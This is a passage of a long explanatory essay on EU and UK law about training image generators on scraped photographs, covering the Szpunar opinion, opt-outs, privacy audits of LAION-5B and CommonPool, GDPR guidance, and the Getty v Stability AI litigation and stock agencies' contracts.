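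The Hungarian court had asked the Luxembourg court four questions, two of them about training. Szpunar advised the judges to declare those two inadmissible. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in any case he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. Most of his practical advice is about the other two questions, which concern the chatbot's answers.

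For completeness, he still explained why the general exception normally permits training, and he found that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. He set two limits, which Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not bypass technical protection or take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. They must also respect valid opt-outs.

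The judges often follow such opinions. They had not set a date for their judgment when this opinion came out. If they follow it completely, they will decline to answer the questions about training, and photographers will have to wait for another case. A referral in Kneschke's case might not help, because that case concerns only the making of a dataset.

Scholars who read the exception more narrowly often start from its purpose. Data mining produces information about existing works, such as how often a word or a colour occurs, whereas a generative model produces new works that resemble the ones it learned from and can compete with them. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* makes a related argument about the three-step test, holding that training may involve reproduction and that if a system's outputs serve as substitutes for the originals, they affect the normal exploitation of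 those works. For example, a customer who generates a picture of a business meeting may no longer buy one from a stock photographer.

In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues for a much broader freedom to train. On this view, training a language model is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns instead of storing protected expression. Even if training involved temporary copies, the general exception would allow them unless the owner had validly opted out.

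The directive's text supports the broader reading of the exception. Its definition of text and data mining covers "any" automated technique and does not require that the information be for human readers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

The narrower reading is stronger under the three-step test, because that test depends on what happens in the market. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, found claims about markets in 34 numbered points of Szpunar's opinion, and 18 of those points cite no source. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, yet he finds no conflict with normal exploitation. He also says that copyright does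 not protect against competition as such, which is standard doctrine but does not establish how large photographers' losses would be. Schrepel notes that an unsourced claim can still be right. However, a court can hardly weigh harm to photographers without some figures.

These objections apply mainly to generative systems. A system that counts bicycles in street photographs produces nothing that competes with the photographs, and researchers who download pictures to train or test it have a much easier case under either reading.

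### What a working opt-out requires now

Szpunar treats robots.txt as a common and suitable way to opt out. He also accepts Google-Extended, a label that website owners can add to that file to refuse the use of their pages for Google's AI models. A refusal in a website's terms might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. That test is close to the Hamburg appeal court's, but the result could well be different for crawlers in 2026.

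The AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes using state-of-the-art technology to identify opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. Szpunar pointed to this summary when he considered how owners could check whether a developer had respected their opt-outs. The summary would be of limited use to Kneschke because it describes sources in general terms, so a photographer cannot look up a particular picture in it.

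The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) describes what such a policy could contain. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable signals, such as metadata in an image file. They also promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, and to name a contact to whom copyright owners can complain. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. That signal does not stop a chatbot from fetching a page to answer a user's question.

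Many dataset builders are outside these rules because the duties apply to companies that provide models, and LAION-5B is a dataset. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A university group that builds a benchmark of photographs may therefore have no duty under the Act to look for opt-outs, and under the research exception it has no duty to obey them.

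A photographer who wants to refuse commercial training can state the refusal in a personal website's robots.txt file, in the image metadata and in plain language. None of these gives complete protection. A robots.txt file applies only to its own website, so it does not cover a copy on a customer's site, and if the picture is on an agency's website, the agency controls the file. Metadata can easily be lost. An opt-out added today also does not undo downloads from 2021.

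Szpunar acknowledges that refusing data mining by blocking Google's bots may also affect how a website appears in search results, because Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. Schrepel argues that this leaves publishers in a weak bargaining position, because a site that disappears from the search engine loses readers while the chatbot can use another source. The same applies to photographers who depend on search engines to find customers. Google-Extended reduces the problem for training because it does not block the search bot, but photographers have to know that it exists.

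### A refusal that fails in law

The appeal court's reason for disregarding the agency's ban on bots does not much help a researcher who read the ban before starting the download. The law requires refusals to be machine-readable because nobody can read the terms of millions of websites, and automated copying would otherwise be impossible. But this researcher has read the terms and knows that the agency objects to bots, even though the clause is in the wrong form for a crawler.

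The research exception gives the researcher a better answer. European legislators decided that copyright owners should not be able to refuse research use at all, because the public benefits from research. They did more than set formal requirements for refusals. The exception would achieve very little if researchers felt bound to obey every refusal anyway. For example, an agency could keep its archive out of a study of racial stereotypes in stock photography. In that case the researcher should go ahead, because the study needs those particular pictures and the agency has an interest in avoiding scrutiny.

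LAION, by contrast, needed a very large number of pictures with accurate descriptions, but it did not need this agency's. A programmer needs only a few minutes to add a website to a list of sites to skip. If so many agencies refused that the dataset lost most of its professional photographs, the loss would be serious, but it would also show how valuable the photographs were and give LAION a reason to ask for a licence. The legal right to ignore a refusal is a poor reason for doing so when a researcher can easily use other pictures.

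LAION also published its list for everyone, including companies that sell image generators. The Hamburg judges saw no legal problem with this, but it weakens the ethical argument from research, because the benefit of research was the reason for overriding the refusal. A team that considers the agency's pictures essential could analyse them privately and leave their web addresses out of the public version.

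It also matters whether the photographer or the agency refused. The agency banned bots "for any purpose", even indexing, perhaps to protect its sales or servers, so the ban is weak evidence of what Kneschke thought of research. A researcher who is unsure can ask, which is practical for a small benchmark and for the largest sources of a bigger dataset. Kneschke's own wishes were clear by the time he sued. Respecting them from then on would mean deleting one entry out of 5.85 billion, which no user of the dataset would notice.

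A team collecting billions of pictures can't fairly be expected to read every website's terms, but it can find out which websites supply the most pictures and read the terms of those. Kluwer Copyright Blog notes that the preambles to the GDPR and the Data Governance Act both describe scientific research as guided by ethical standards. The court's reported reasons in Kneschke's case don't include such a requirement, so a team can qualify for the research exception without discussing whether to respect a refusal. An ethics board could require that discussion before the download starts, while skipping a website is still easy.

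## The people pictured in LAION-5B and CommonPool

Since 2022, people have examined who appears in the pictures linked from LAION-5B and from CommonPool, a later and larger dataset of links. They found patients, named children and victims of abuse, few of whom could have brought a copyright claim like Kneschke's.

### A patient's photographs

In September 2022 a Californian artist who calls herself Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of her face to Have I Been Trained, a website that searches LAION-5B for similar pictures. It returned two pictures that her surgeon had taken in 2013, before and after an operation. She had signed a form that allowed only private use by her doctor. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects the pictures left his practice afterwards. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) confirmed the match from her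 records. Its journalists also found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset, though some of the patients may have agreed to publication.

The surgeon or his practice presumably owned the copyright, so Lapine had no say under copyright law. When a friend asked LAION how to remove the pictures, the engineer Romain Beaumont replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. LAION had a removal form, but only for European citizens, and only if a name accompanied the picture. Requiring a name made little sense even then, because face search services could already identify an unlabelled face.

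### Children named in captions

Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children. For each report, the organisation reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, so about 3% or more of those entries showed children from a single country. Such a high rate suggests that the researchers searched for these pictures instead of sampling at random. The true totals are surely higher, but nobody can estimate them by scaling up these counts.

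One picture showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the data embedded in the file gave both girls' names and the hospital's precise location. Another caption gave the full names and ages of two boys and the name of their preschool in Perth. Many of the pictures came from family blogs or school websites, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. Another picture was a still from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results. Other pictures showed First Nations children, whose communities often restrict photographs of the dead during mourning, a restriction that no standard copyright licence covers.

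Human Rights Watch also argues that these pictures help image generators make convincing fakes of other children. It cites at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne who reported that people had turned their social media photographs into sexual deepfakes. It does not show that the tools used in those cases were trained on LAION-5B, but its complaint about privacy does not depend on that link.

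LAION confirmed that the pictures were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It added that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the web.

### Abuse material and the cleaned re-release

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, with lists of known abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where possible. The researchers found many hundreds of known images, and new ones that outside organisations verified. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images in total, while LAION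 cites 1,008 links from the study that still worked.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) announced that European data protection law required immediate deletion of the material. It later complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist one day before publication. The complaint is fair, because an earlier private warning would have let LAION act sooner.

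In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. Child protection organisations had supplied about 16 million hashes, and LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched those hashes or Thiel's, without opening any of them. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material already identified, since a hash list cannot detect an abuse image that nobody has reported.

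LAION also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent, although it said it had confirmed private information in only some of them. Human Rights Watch (2024) acknowledged the removal. LAION's account of the clean-up describes no wider search for children or patients, so the clean-up probably did not help families whose pictures Human Rights Watch had not found.

### The CommonPool audit

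CommonPool, released in 2023, lists 12.8 billion pictures and captions from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in any text inside the pictures. They then checked flagged items by hand, because the software often flagged random digits as identity numbers.

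They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

The audit's most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search found 3,634 pictures that the team could download, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. For 168 of these, the team found an online profile or news article that matched on at least three details, such as job title and city. Scaling this up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such pictures. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords missed some résumés and some real applicants have no public profile. Some résumés also included other people's details, such as referees' contact information or children's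 dates of birth.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect faces by running face detection software on every picture, and the standard download program blurs the faces it found. To test the software, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random pictures from their sample and checked by hand the pictures in which only Amazon's program had found a face. The makers' software had detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 pictures and missed every face in 854 others. That failure rate is only a few per cent, but across the whole dataset it means 100 to 119 million pictures with unblurred faces. Most of those faces are tiny and would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed a child under 13.

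Users can also turn blurring off with a single setting, and the published face coordinates make it easy to cut the faces out. Blurring does not change the captions either. The audit found 142 entries that gave a person's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Some came from news articles, and the people in them had probably agreed to speak to a reporter, but not necessarily to be in a training set.

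### What data protection law adds

A copyright exception does not satisfy the GDPR, which sets separate conditions for using information about people.

| GDPR rule | What it requires | Difficulty with a scraped dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | The user needs a legal ground, such as consent or legitimate interests | Nobody asked the people pictured |
| Notice | The user must inform them, or publish a notice if contacting each one is impossible or disproportionate | Few people will ever see a public notice |
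| Sensitive data | Information about health, religion or sexual orientation needs a further justification, such as explicit consent | Software cannot reliably find it all |
| Objection | A person can object to a use based on legitimate interests | The person has to know about the use |
| Erasure | A person can ask for deletion, subject to exceptions | Other people hold copies |

LAION is based in Germany, so the GDPR applies to its work wherever the people pictured live. In principle, Lapine therefore has rights against LAION, even though its form was for Europeans. It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to CommonPool's makers. Hong and colleagues suggest that it could apply to an American team if scraping counts as monitoring people in Europe, as regulators argued against Clearview AI.

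A dataset builder without consent from the people pictured will usually rely on legitimate interests, which means weighing its own interests against theirs and what they could reasonably expect. A parent who posted a birthday picture in 2012 could hardly have expected an image generator to learn from it. Health data requires a further justification in addition to legitimate interests. One covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", but Lapine never published her pictures. Another covers scientific research, with safeguards, and a non-profit could more plausibly try to use it than a company selling an image generator. German copyright law may therefore allow LAION to download a medical photograph that data protection law forbids it to use.

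An ordinary portrait is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when somebody processes it to identify the person. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat every unblurred face as biometric data.

American law is weaker on this point. California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy laws. Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper cannot claim the exemption for a whole dataset, because the laws require a reasonable basis for believing that each person made the information public. Their argument is persuasive for a leaked passport but much less so for a politician's press photograph. They want state attorneys general to bring cases on this basis and legislatures to exclude indiscriminate scraping from the exemption.

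### Why erasure rarely reaches the copies

People have to find pictures of themselves before they can use these rights. LAION used to offer a search tool for this, but it was offline by the time of the 2025 audit. Such a tool also makes it easier to find pictures of other people.

LAION now accepts removal requests from people who appear in a picture. In *Questions, answered*, it promises to delete verified entries from the copies it controls and from future releases, but not from old releases that circulate on file-sharing networks. Getting a response was harder in 2023, according to alexjc, a Hugging Face user in the EU who posted a public complaint there titled *Legal issue(s)*. alexjc also pointed out that Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a dataset, so an entry deleted from the latest version would remain in the history. This is one person's account, and the thread ended without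 a formal answer from LAION.

People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit. Many of these may have been repeats, but there is no list of who holds a copy. Each organisation that trains a model on the data has its own duties under the GDPR, so a person pictured in it would have to write to each one.

Removing a picture's influence from a trained model is also difficult. When Ars Technica asked Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, whether the image generator Stable Diffusion could forget particular pictures, he replied that further training could reduce their influence. He offered no plan for doing so when people like Lapine asked. Developers of text models face a similar problem. Anthropic warns that it has limited ability to identify one person's information in its training data, and OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal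 data removal from ChatGPT* offers to stop information from appearing in answers, which does not remove it from the model.

LAION disputed that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data verbatim. That is wrong as a general claim, because Hong and colleagues cite researchers who extracted more than a thousand training pictures from image generators. Such datasets contain billions of pictures, so any one child's photograph is unlikely to reappear exactly, but the child's parents have no practical way to check.

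### What regulators have said

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which warn that scraping often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned. The draft applies to private-sector organisations, and the public could comment on it until 30 October, according to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. It also covers organisations that acquire a dataset somebody else has scraped, as Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains. A company that trained on LAION's list instead of making its own would therefore still be responsible.

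According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the draft treats legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis and effectively rules out consent. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* reports that collecting sensitive data incidentally would not automatically be unlawful if the developer had concrete safeguards before, during and after training. Under that approach, a company that collected Lapine's pictures would have to show that it had seriously tried to filter out such material.

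The draft also acknowledges that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises this admission but objects that the requirements do not always take these limits into account. If unlearning is so difficult, safeguards applied before training matter most.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would state expressly that AI training can rely on legitimate interests. The EU's data protection bodies supported this in February 2026, provided there were safeguards, but member states opposed it in April, according to Agence Europe (2026). The law firm Noerr, which favoured the article, reports in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the member states would keep only a weaker statement in the preamble. Without the article, developers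 could still rely on the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interests to train on personal data.

### The makers' defence

According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, LAION's makers assumed that anything on the open web was "intended to be shared freely". The datasheet acknowledges that nobody notified the people pictured and that they might not have agreed to the upload. The University of Washington had told the team that the project needed no ethics review, partly because the data were public. That reasoning suits a celebrity's press photograph but applies poorly to the preschool picture, because hardly anyone outside the school would have come across it before LAION listed it with the boys' names.

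LAION also argues that removing a picture from its original website is the best protection, since other crawlers can find it there. This is true for future downloads. In the CommonPool audit, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so new users could not get those pictures, although the captions were still in the dataset. But some people cannot get a picture removed from the original website. Lapine could not ask the surgeon for help because he had died, and a four-year-old cannot write to a web host. LAION can remove a link whether or not the website cooperates, as it did with the 399 links from Human Rights Watch.

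The makers' best argument is that outsiders can audit open datasets. Lapine, Human Rights Watch, Thiel and Hong's team could make their discoveries because the lists were public. Companies that keep their training data secret have probably collected similar pictures from the same web, but outsiders can't check. Regulators who pursued only the makers of open datasets would reward secrecy, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could push developers towards it.

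Auditors need access, but that does not require letting everyone download the dataset. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel's view that a scrape of the whole internet should have stayed within research, "if anything". The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had all trained on parts of LAION-5B. In 2024 LAION moved some way towards restricting its data to research by asking users of Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to research use. But the dataset's licence allows commercial use, though LAION strongly advises against industrial use. CommonPool's makers also intended their dataset for academic research but chose a licence that permits commercial use.

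The audits also came late. Thiel's study appeared 21 months after LAION-5B was released in March 2022. LAION now recommends that dataset builders filter their data using hash lists from child protection organisations. It describes about a thousand of the abuse links as already well known, so checking against those lists before the first release would probably have caught many of those links.

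## Getty Images, the stock agencies and their photographers

Getty Images, one of the world's largest stock agencies, could afford to take users of LAION-5B to court, unlike Lapine and the Brazilian families. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, for training on its pictures without permission. Getty owns some of those pictures and licenses the rest from photographers. It launched its own image generator the same year, so its interests only partly overlapped with the photographers'.

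### What Getty claimed and what it dropped

The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (4 November 2025) describes how Getty's pictures reached Stable Diffusion. The developers trained every version of the model on parts of LAION-5B. Stability admitted for the purposes of the case that one of those parts listed about 12.3 million photographs, videos and illustrations from Getty's websites. The developers downloaded the files and stored them on rented Amazon servers. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith declined to estimate how many Getty pictures the models were trained on, partly because the developers had filtered the lists before training and nobody had shown how much the filters removed.

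Getty considers its pictures especially useful for machine learning because they come with detailed captions. The copies on its websites have a grey watermark with the agency's name and, on photographs, the photographer's name below it. Customers get a copy without the watermark only when they buy a licence.

Getty originally claimed that Stability had copied its pictures in training, that Stable Diffusion's outputs also copied them, and that Stability had infringed a separate right in Getty's database. It dropped all three claims near the end of the trial in June 2025. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, and British copyright law does not cover copying abroad. Stability had always maintained that the training took place on servers in other countries. Stability had also blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples of infringing outputs, which gave Getty most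 of what it could have won on the outputs claim. The database claim depended on the other two.

The court therefore never considered whether Stability needed permission to train on the pictures. A photographer in Leeds whose work Stability had used would have faced the same obstacle, because a developer can choose which country's law applies to its copying by choosing where to rent servers.

### Why the model was not an "infringing copy"

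Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model, which people in Britain had downloaded. British law forbids a business from importing or distributing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. For example, the rule stops a trader from printing pirated books abroad and selling them in London.

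Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article because making them had involved copying its pictures, which would have been an infringement if done in Britain. On this argument, it did not matter whether the weights contained any pictures.

Stability replied that an "article" had to be a physical object, but the judge disagreed. When Parliament passed the statute in 1988, people stored electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape. However, the statute covers storage "in any medium", and she read that as including cloud storage. Otherwise copyright owners would lose this protection whenever someone made and traded copies electronically. This part of the ruling helps photographers because most copies of their work are now electronic.

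She agreed with Stability, however, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. In a 2004 case, a judge had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second in which it held Sony's data, and Smith reasoned that something that has never held a copy cannot be an infringing copy. Training changes a model's weights, but according to expert evidence that Getty did not challenge, the weights record statistical patterns, not the pictures. The pictures in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

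The weights are too small to hold all the training pictures, but they could still hold a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training pictures, probably mainly because the training data contains duplicates. Getty did not allege that the weights contained any of its pictures, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorised one. A photographer who could get a near-duplicate of their own picture out of a model would have a stronger case than Getty's. The U.S. Copyright Office used one such picture, a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, as an example.

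Getty also warned that companies could avoid British copyright law by training abroad and importing the trained model. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This reading of "copy" is persuasive, but it leaves open the loophole Getty described.

Even a successful appeal would close only part of the loophole. The judge said that if Getty had been right about the law, downloading the model to a British computer would have counted as importing it, and there may have been millions of downloads. Using the model through a website that runs it on foreign servers would still not have counted, because no copy enters the country. A developer could therefore keep its model abroad and sell access to British customers.

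She also found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that its training data came from the internet without the copyright owners' consent. In June 2022, two months before the public release, staff discussed the matter in an internal chat that included the company's founder, Emad Mostaque. They expected that people who came to see the model as a threat to their livelihoods would complain about unpaid use of their work. They predicted that, whatever the law turned out to be, "there is going to be a ton of noise over it".

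### The watermarks

Stable Diffusion was trained on so many watermarked pictures that it sometimes produced imitation watermarks. Getty's trade mark claim over these succeeded in part. The judge found that version 1, when people used it through Stability's own services, had infringed the trade marks of iStock, a stock site that Getty owns, and that version 2 had infringed Getty's own marks.

The judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on three example pictures, including one of a Japanese temple garden. There was no evidence that anyone in Britain had produced a watermark with the later versions. She rejected the claim that Stability had damaged the reputation of the marks. She also held that Stability was not liable for the copies of version 1 released on the web pages of a German university research group, although Stability had supplied the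 computing power to train it.

Trade marks show customers which business is behind a product, so this was a win for Getty and not for the photographers, even though their names appear in the real watermarks. It may even hurt the photographers if developers respond by removing watermarks from training data. That avoids the trade mark problem, but the developers still train on the pictures, and photographers lose a visible clue that they have done so. Stability's staff discussed removing watermarks in February 2023, when one estimate in the chat put watermarked images at "half the data".

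### What the court left open

The judgment does not make it lawful to train on photographs in Britain. The judge sought to prevent that misunderstanding in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court ruling of 16 December on the final order. She dismissed the claims that Getty had dropped, but required the order to record that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody in Britain or elsewhere could suggest that the court had decided them.

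She also allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". No court had considered the question for an AI model before, and she thought "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She did not allow Stability to appeal on the trade marks. Stability had by then retired all the versions in dispute, so Getty's appeal matters mainly for other models.

The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. The appeal is limited in scope, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Permission to appeal covers the import and distribution of the finished model, so a win for Getty would still not establish whether a laboratory in Britain may train on photographs without a licence. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States.

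### One photographer for fifty thousand

Thomas Barwick, an American photographer with about 35,000 photographs on Getty's websites, joined Getty's case as a claimant through his company. The company wanted to represent everyone else who had licensed work exclusively to Getty, more than 50,000 copyright owners, but the High Court refused in January 2025.

English law lets one claimant represent many others without asking them, provided that they all have the same interest in the claim. McCormick and Patel (2025), in *RepresentAItive Actions*, explain that Barwick's group failed this test because the court must be able to tell who belongs to a group without first deciding who wins. The group consisted of exclusive licensors whose copyright Stability had infringed, and nobody could identify them until the trial was over. If Stability won, the group would have no members, and it would be unclear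 whom the judgment bound.

The judge compared this with a 1901 case about the rights of fruit and vegetable growers at Covent Garden market. In that case, a court could identify the growers before it decided what rights they had.

The claimants also offered a second description, which covered people who had signed an exclusive licence with Getty and whose works Stability had used in training. The contracts could prove the licence, but the photographers had no means of proving that Stability had used their works. Stability admitted only that it had used "at least some" pictures from Getty's websites. Each photographer would have had to show that Stability had downloaded a particular picture in Britain. Stability was best placed to know which pictures it had used, because LAION's public list shows only which ones were available, not which ones passed Stability's filters.

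According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Stability also objected that the owners' different contracts with Getty would need individual assessment. Stability warned that the court would face "an untriable mess". The judge agreed that neither side had worked out how a trial would deal with the group, and she would have refused permission for that reason too.

Freshfields' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) reports that a month later the court let Getty sue over its exclusively licensed pictures without bringing in the photographers who owned them. In return, Getty promised to cover Stability's damages and reasonable legal costs if any of those photographers later sued for the same thing. It also promised to take reasonable steps to enforce a clause in their contracts that gives Getty control over legal claims.

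This protected Stability from paying twice, which is fair to a defendant. But it also meant that Getty, which represented the photographers, had promised the company it accused of copying their work that it would try to stop them from suing separately. Photographers who wanted to settle, or who cared more about removing their pictures from the training data than about money, had no say in how Getty ran the case.

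Most of the photographers may well have been content for Getty to sue. Few could have paid for a case that took three years and an unusual number of hearings before the trial. But Getty's power to sue came from its contracts, and it did not have to show that the photographers supported the lawsuit.

### Proving who owns a picture

Even Getty had trouble proving its rights to some of the works in the small sample used at trial. It dropped its claims to four of them. It failed to prove that it owned two others, both by a photographer in Australia, because it could not show which company in the Getty group had employed him when he took them. A laboratory that buys a licence for a large training set relies on the same kind of records, which usually no court has checked.

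Getty also had to show that its licences from photographers allowed it to sue. In Britain, a company with a licence to a picture can sue over it only if the licence excludes everyone else, including the photographer, and belongs to a single company. The High Court examined sample contracts, and those from 2007 to 2011 gave the rights to every company in the Getty group. Such a licence is exclusive under American law but not under English law, so Getty could not sue in Britain under these contracts. It could sue under the sample contracts for 2014 to 2018, because it had changed the wording.

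None of this affected what Getty could sell. A licence that doesn't allow Getty to sue in London can still allow it to supply photographs to customers or train its own generator on them.

### What the photographers had signed

Getty normally owns the copyright in photographs its employees take. Freelancers hired by the day to cover an event either transfer their copyright to Getty or grant it a permanent exclusive licence. Contributors like Barwick keep their copyright and license their pictures to Getty.

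A contributor contract from February 2007 gave Getty a worldwide, exclusive right to "distribute, market, sublicense, rent, use, copy, reproduce" and publish the pictures. A later contract also let Getty modify most of them "in any medium and for any purpose", and let Getty and its distributors set the terms of customers' use. They promised not to license the pictures for defamatory, pornographic or otherwise illegal uses, but the clause had no other restriction on subject or technology.

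Nobody who signed in 2007 was thinking of image generators, so a photographer could argue that the contract was for selling pictures to publishers, not for building a product that might replace those pictures. The court did not have to decide this. The argument looks weak because New York law, which governs these contracts, treats the written words as the best evidence of what the parties intended, and a right to "use" and "copy" is very broad.

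Each new version of a contract covers everything the photographer has already submitted, so a picture from 2007 can come under terms written many years later. Since June 2014, all the contracts have allowed Getty to amend them on its own, for instance by posting an update on its website.

Between 2015 and 2017 Getty moved iStock's contributors to a new contract. They were supposed to type "I Agree", but they could postpone or ignore the form. After a certain date, Getty treated those who had not responded as having accepted and let them continue uploading. It conceded in court that these contributors had not signed the new contract. The law requires a signature for an exclusive licence, so Getty could not rely on the new terms to sue.

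iStock's exclusive contributors could not shop around either. The contract let them show their pictures in an online portfolio and sell prints or T-shirts, but not license the digital files to anyone else. Getty's barrister told the court that no sensible reading of the contract allowed photographers to license their pictures for AI training themselves. An exclusive contributor who would have liked to sell to a more generous developer therefore had to leave that decision to the agency.

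Getty accused Stability of exploiting creators without regard for their rights. Getty has treated photographers better than Stability did, because they chose to work with Getty and it pays them when their pictures sell. But agreeing to a contract that permits every use, and that the agency can change on its own, is far from giving informed consent to any particular use. The agency that banned bots in Kneschke's case also made a decision for a photographer without necessarily knowing what he wanted, though it was refusing a use rather than permitting one.

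### The agencies' own generators

Getty built its generator with NVIDIA. It trained the generator on its "creative" library of ready-made stock pictures for uses such as advertising, and left out its news pictures of real people and events. At the launch in September 2023, Getty promised contributors a yearly share of the revenue. One part of the share would be the same for every picture used in training, and the other would depend on how much the photographer's pictures earned in ordinary sales.

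Shutterstock, another large agency, began licensing pictures to OpenAI in 2021. In October 2022 it announced that it would offer images made with OpenAI's generator DALL-E and set up a fund to pay contributors whose pictures had helped to train the generator. Many contributors therefore learned of the arrangement only after the training. Shutterstock later added a setting that lets contributors keep their work out of future datasets.

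Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, largely on pictures from its agency Adobe Stock and released it in March 2023. It relied on its existing contributor agreement and gave contributors no way to opt out. Some complained that they had never agreed to help build a competitor to their own pictures, even if the agreement allowed it. Adobe replied that the agreement covered the use and that it would pay them. It first paid them that September, based on how many pictures each contributor had in the collection and how often customers had licensed them over a year.

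The contributors objected that they had accepted Adobe's terms to sell pictures, and that the company had then used the same terms for something that could reduce those sales. This is a complaint about fairness, not infringement, and Adobe's reply answers only the copyright question.

Payment helps, but it is unlikely to be large for any one picture. If an agency shared $10 million equally among 100 million pictures, each would earn ten cents. Paying by past sales gives more to successful photographers, but the pictures that sell best are not necessarily the ones that improve a model most. A rare, well-described photograph of a surgical instrument may improve a model more than another photograph of an office handshake, yet it earns less under that formula.

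The agencies' interests also differ from those of their photographers. If a customer generates a picture instead of licensing one, the agency can make up for the lost sale with money from the generator. The photographer loses a fee and gets a small share of a fund. An agency could reduce this conflict by asking photographers for permission before it trains a model on their pictures, and it would probably lose little if a few refused. It could also publish what it pays per picture.

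### Model releases older than the technology

Agencies usually ask for a model release, signed by the subject, before they sell a picture for advertising. One of the works in the London trial was a picture that Devon Stephens took in April 2007 and uploaded to iStock that November. He recalled in a letter to Getty that he uploaded it "along with model releases". Stability did not contest at trial that it had used the picture in training.

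The people who signed those releases did so about fifteen years before Stable Diffusion existed. They could expect to appear in a brochure or an advertisement, perhaps an embarrassing one, but not that software would learn from their picture how to generate people who do not exist. A broadly worded release may well prevent them from suing an agency over this, but it is not informed consent, because nobody could have explained this use to them when they signed.

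Stability had no licence from Getty, so it could not rely on the release. If Getty had trained its own generator on the same picture, it would have had the photographer's permission and the subject's signed release. That difference matters, but both documents were older than the technology, and neither shows that the people who signed would have agreed to this use.

The harm to someone in a staged stock photograph is usually small. It grows if a machine learning model can reproduce the picture, or if a developer uses it for face recognition. Getty introduced a new release form in 2022 that deals with biometric data and machine learning, which suggests it did not consider the older forms adequate for every use. An agency that wants to license old pictures for face recognition could offer only those with the newer kind of release, or ask photographers to contact the people pictured again.

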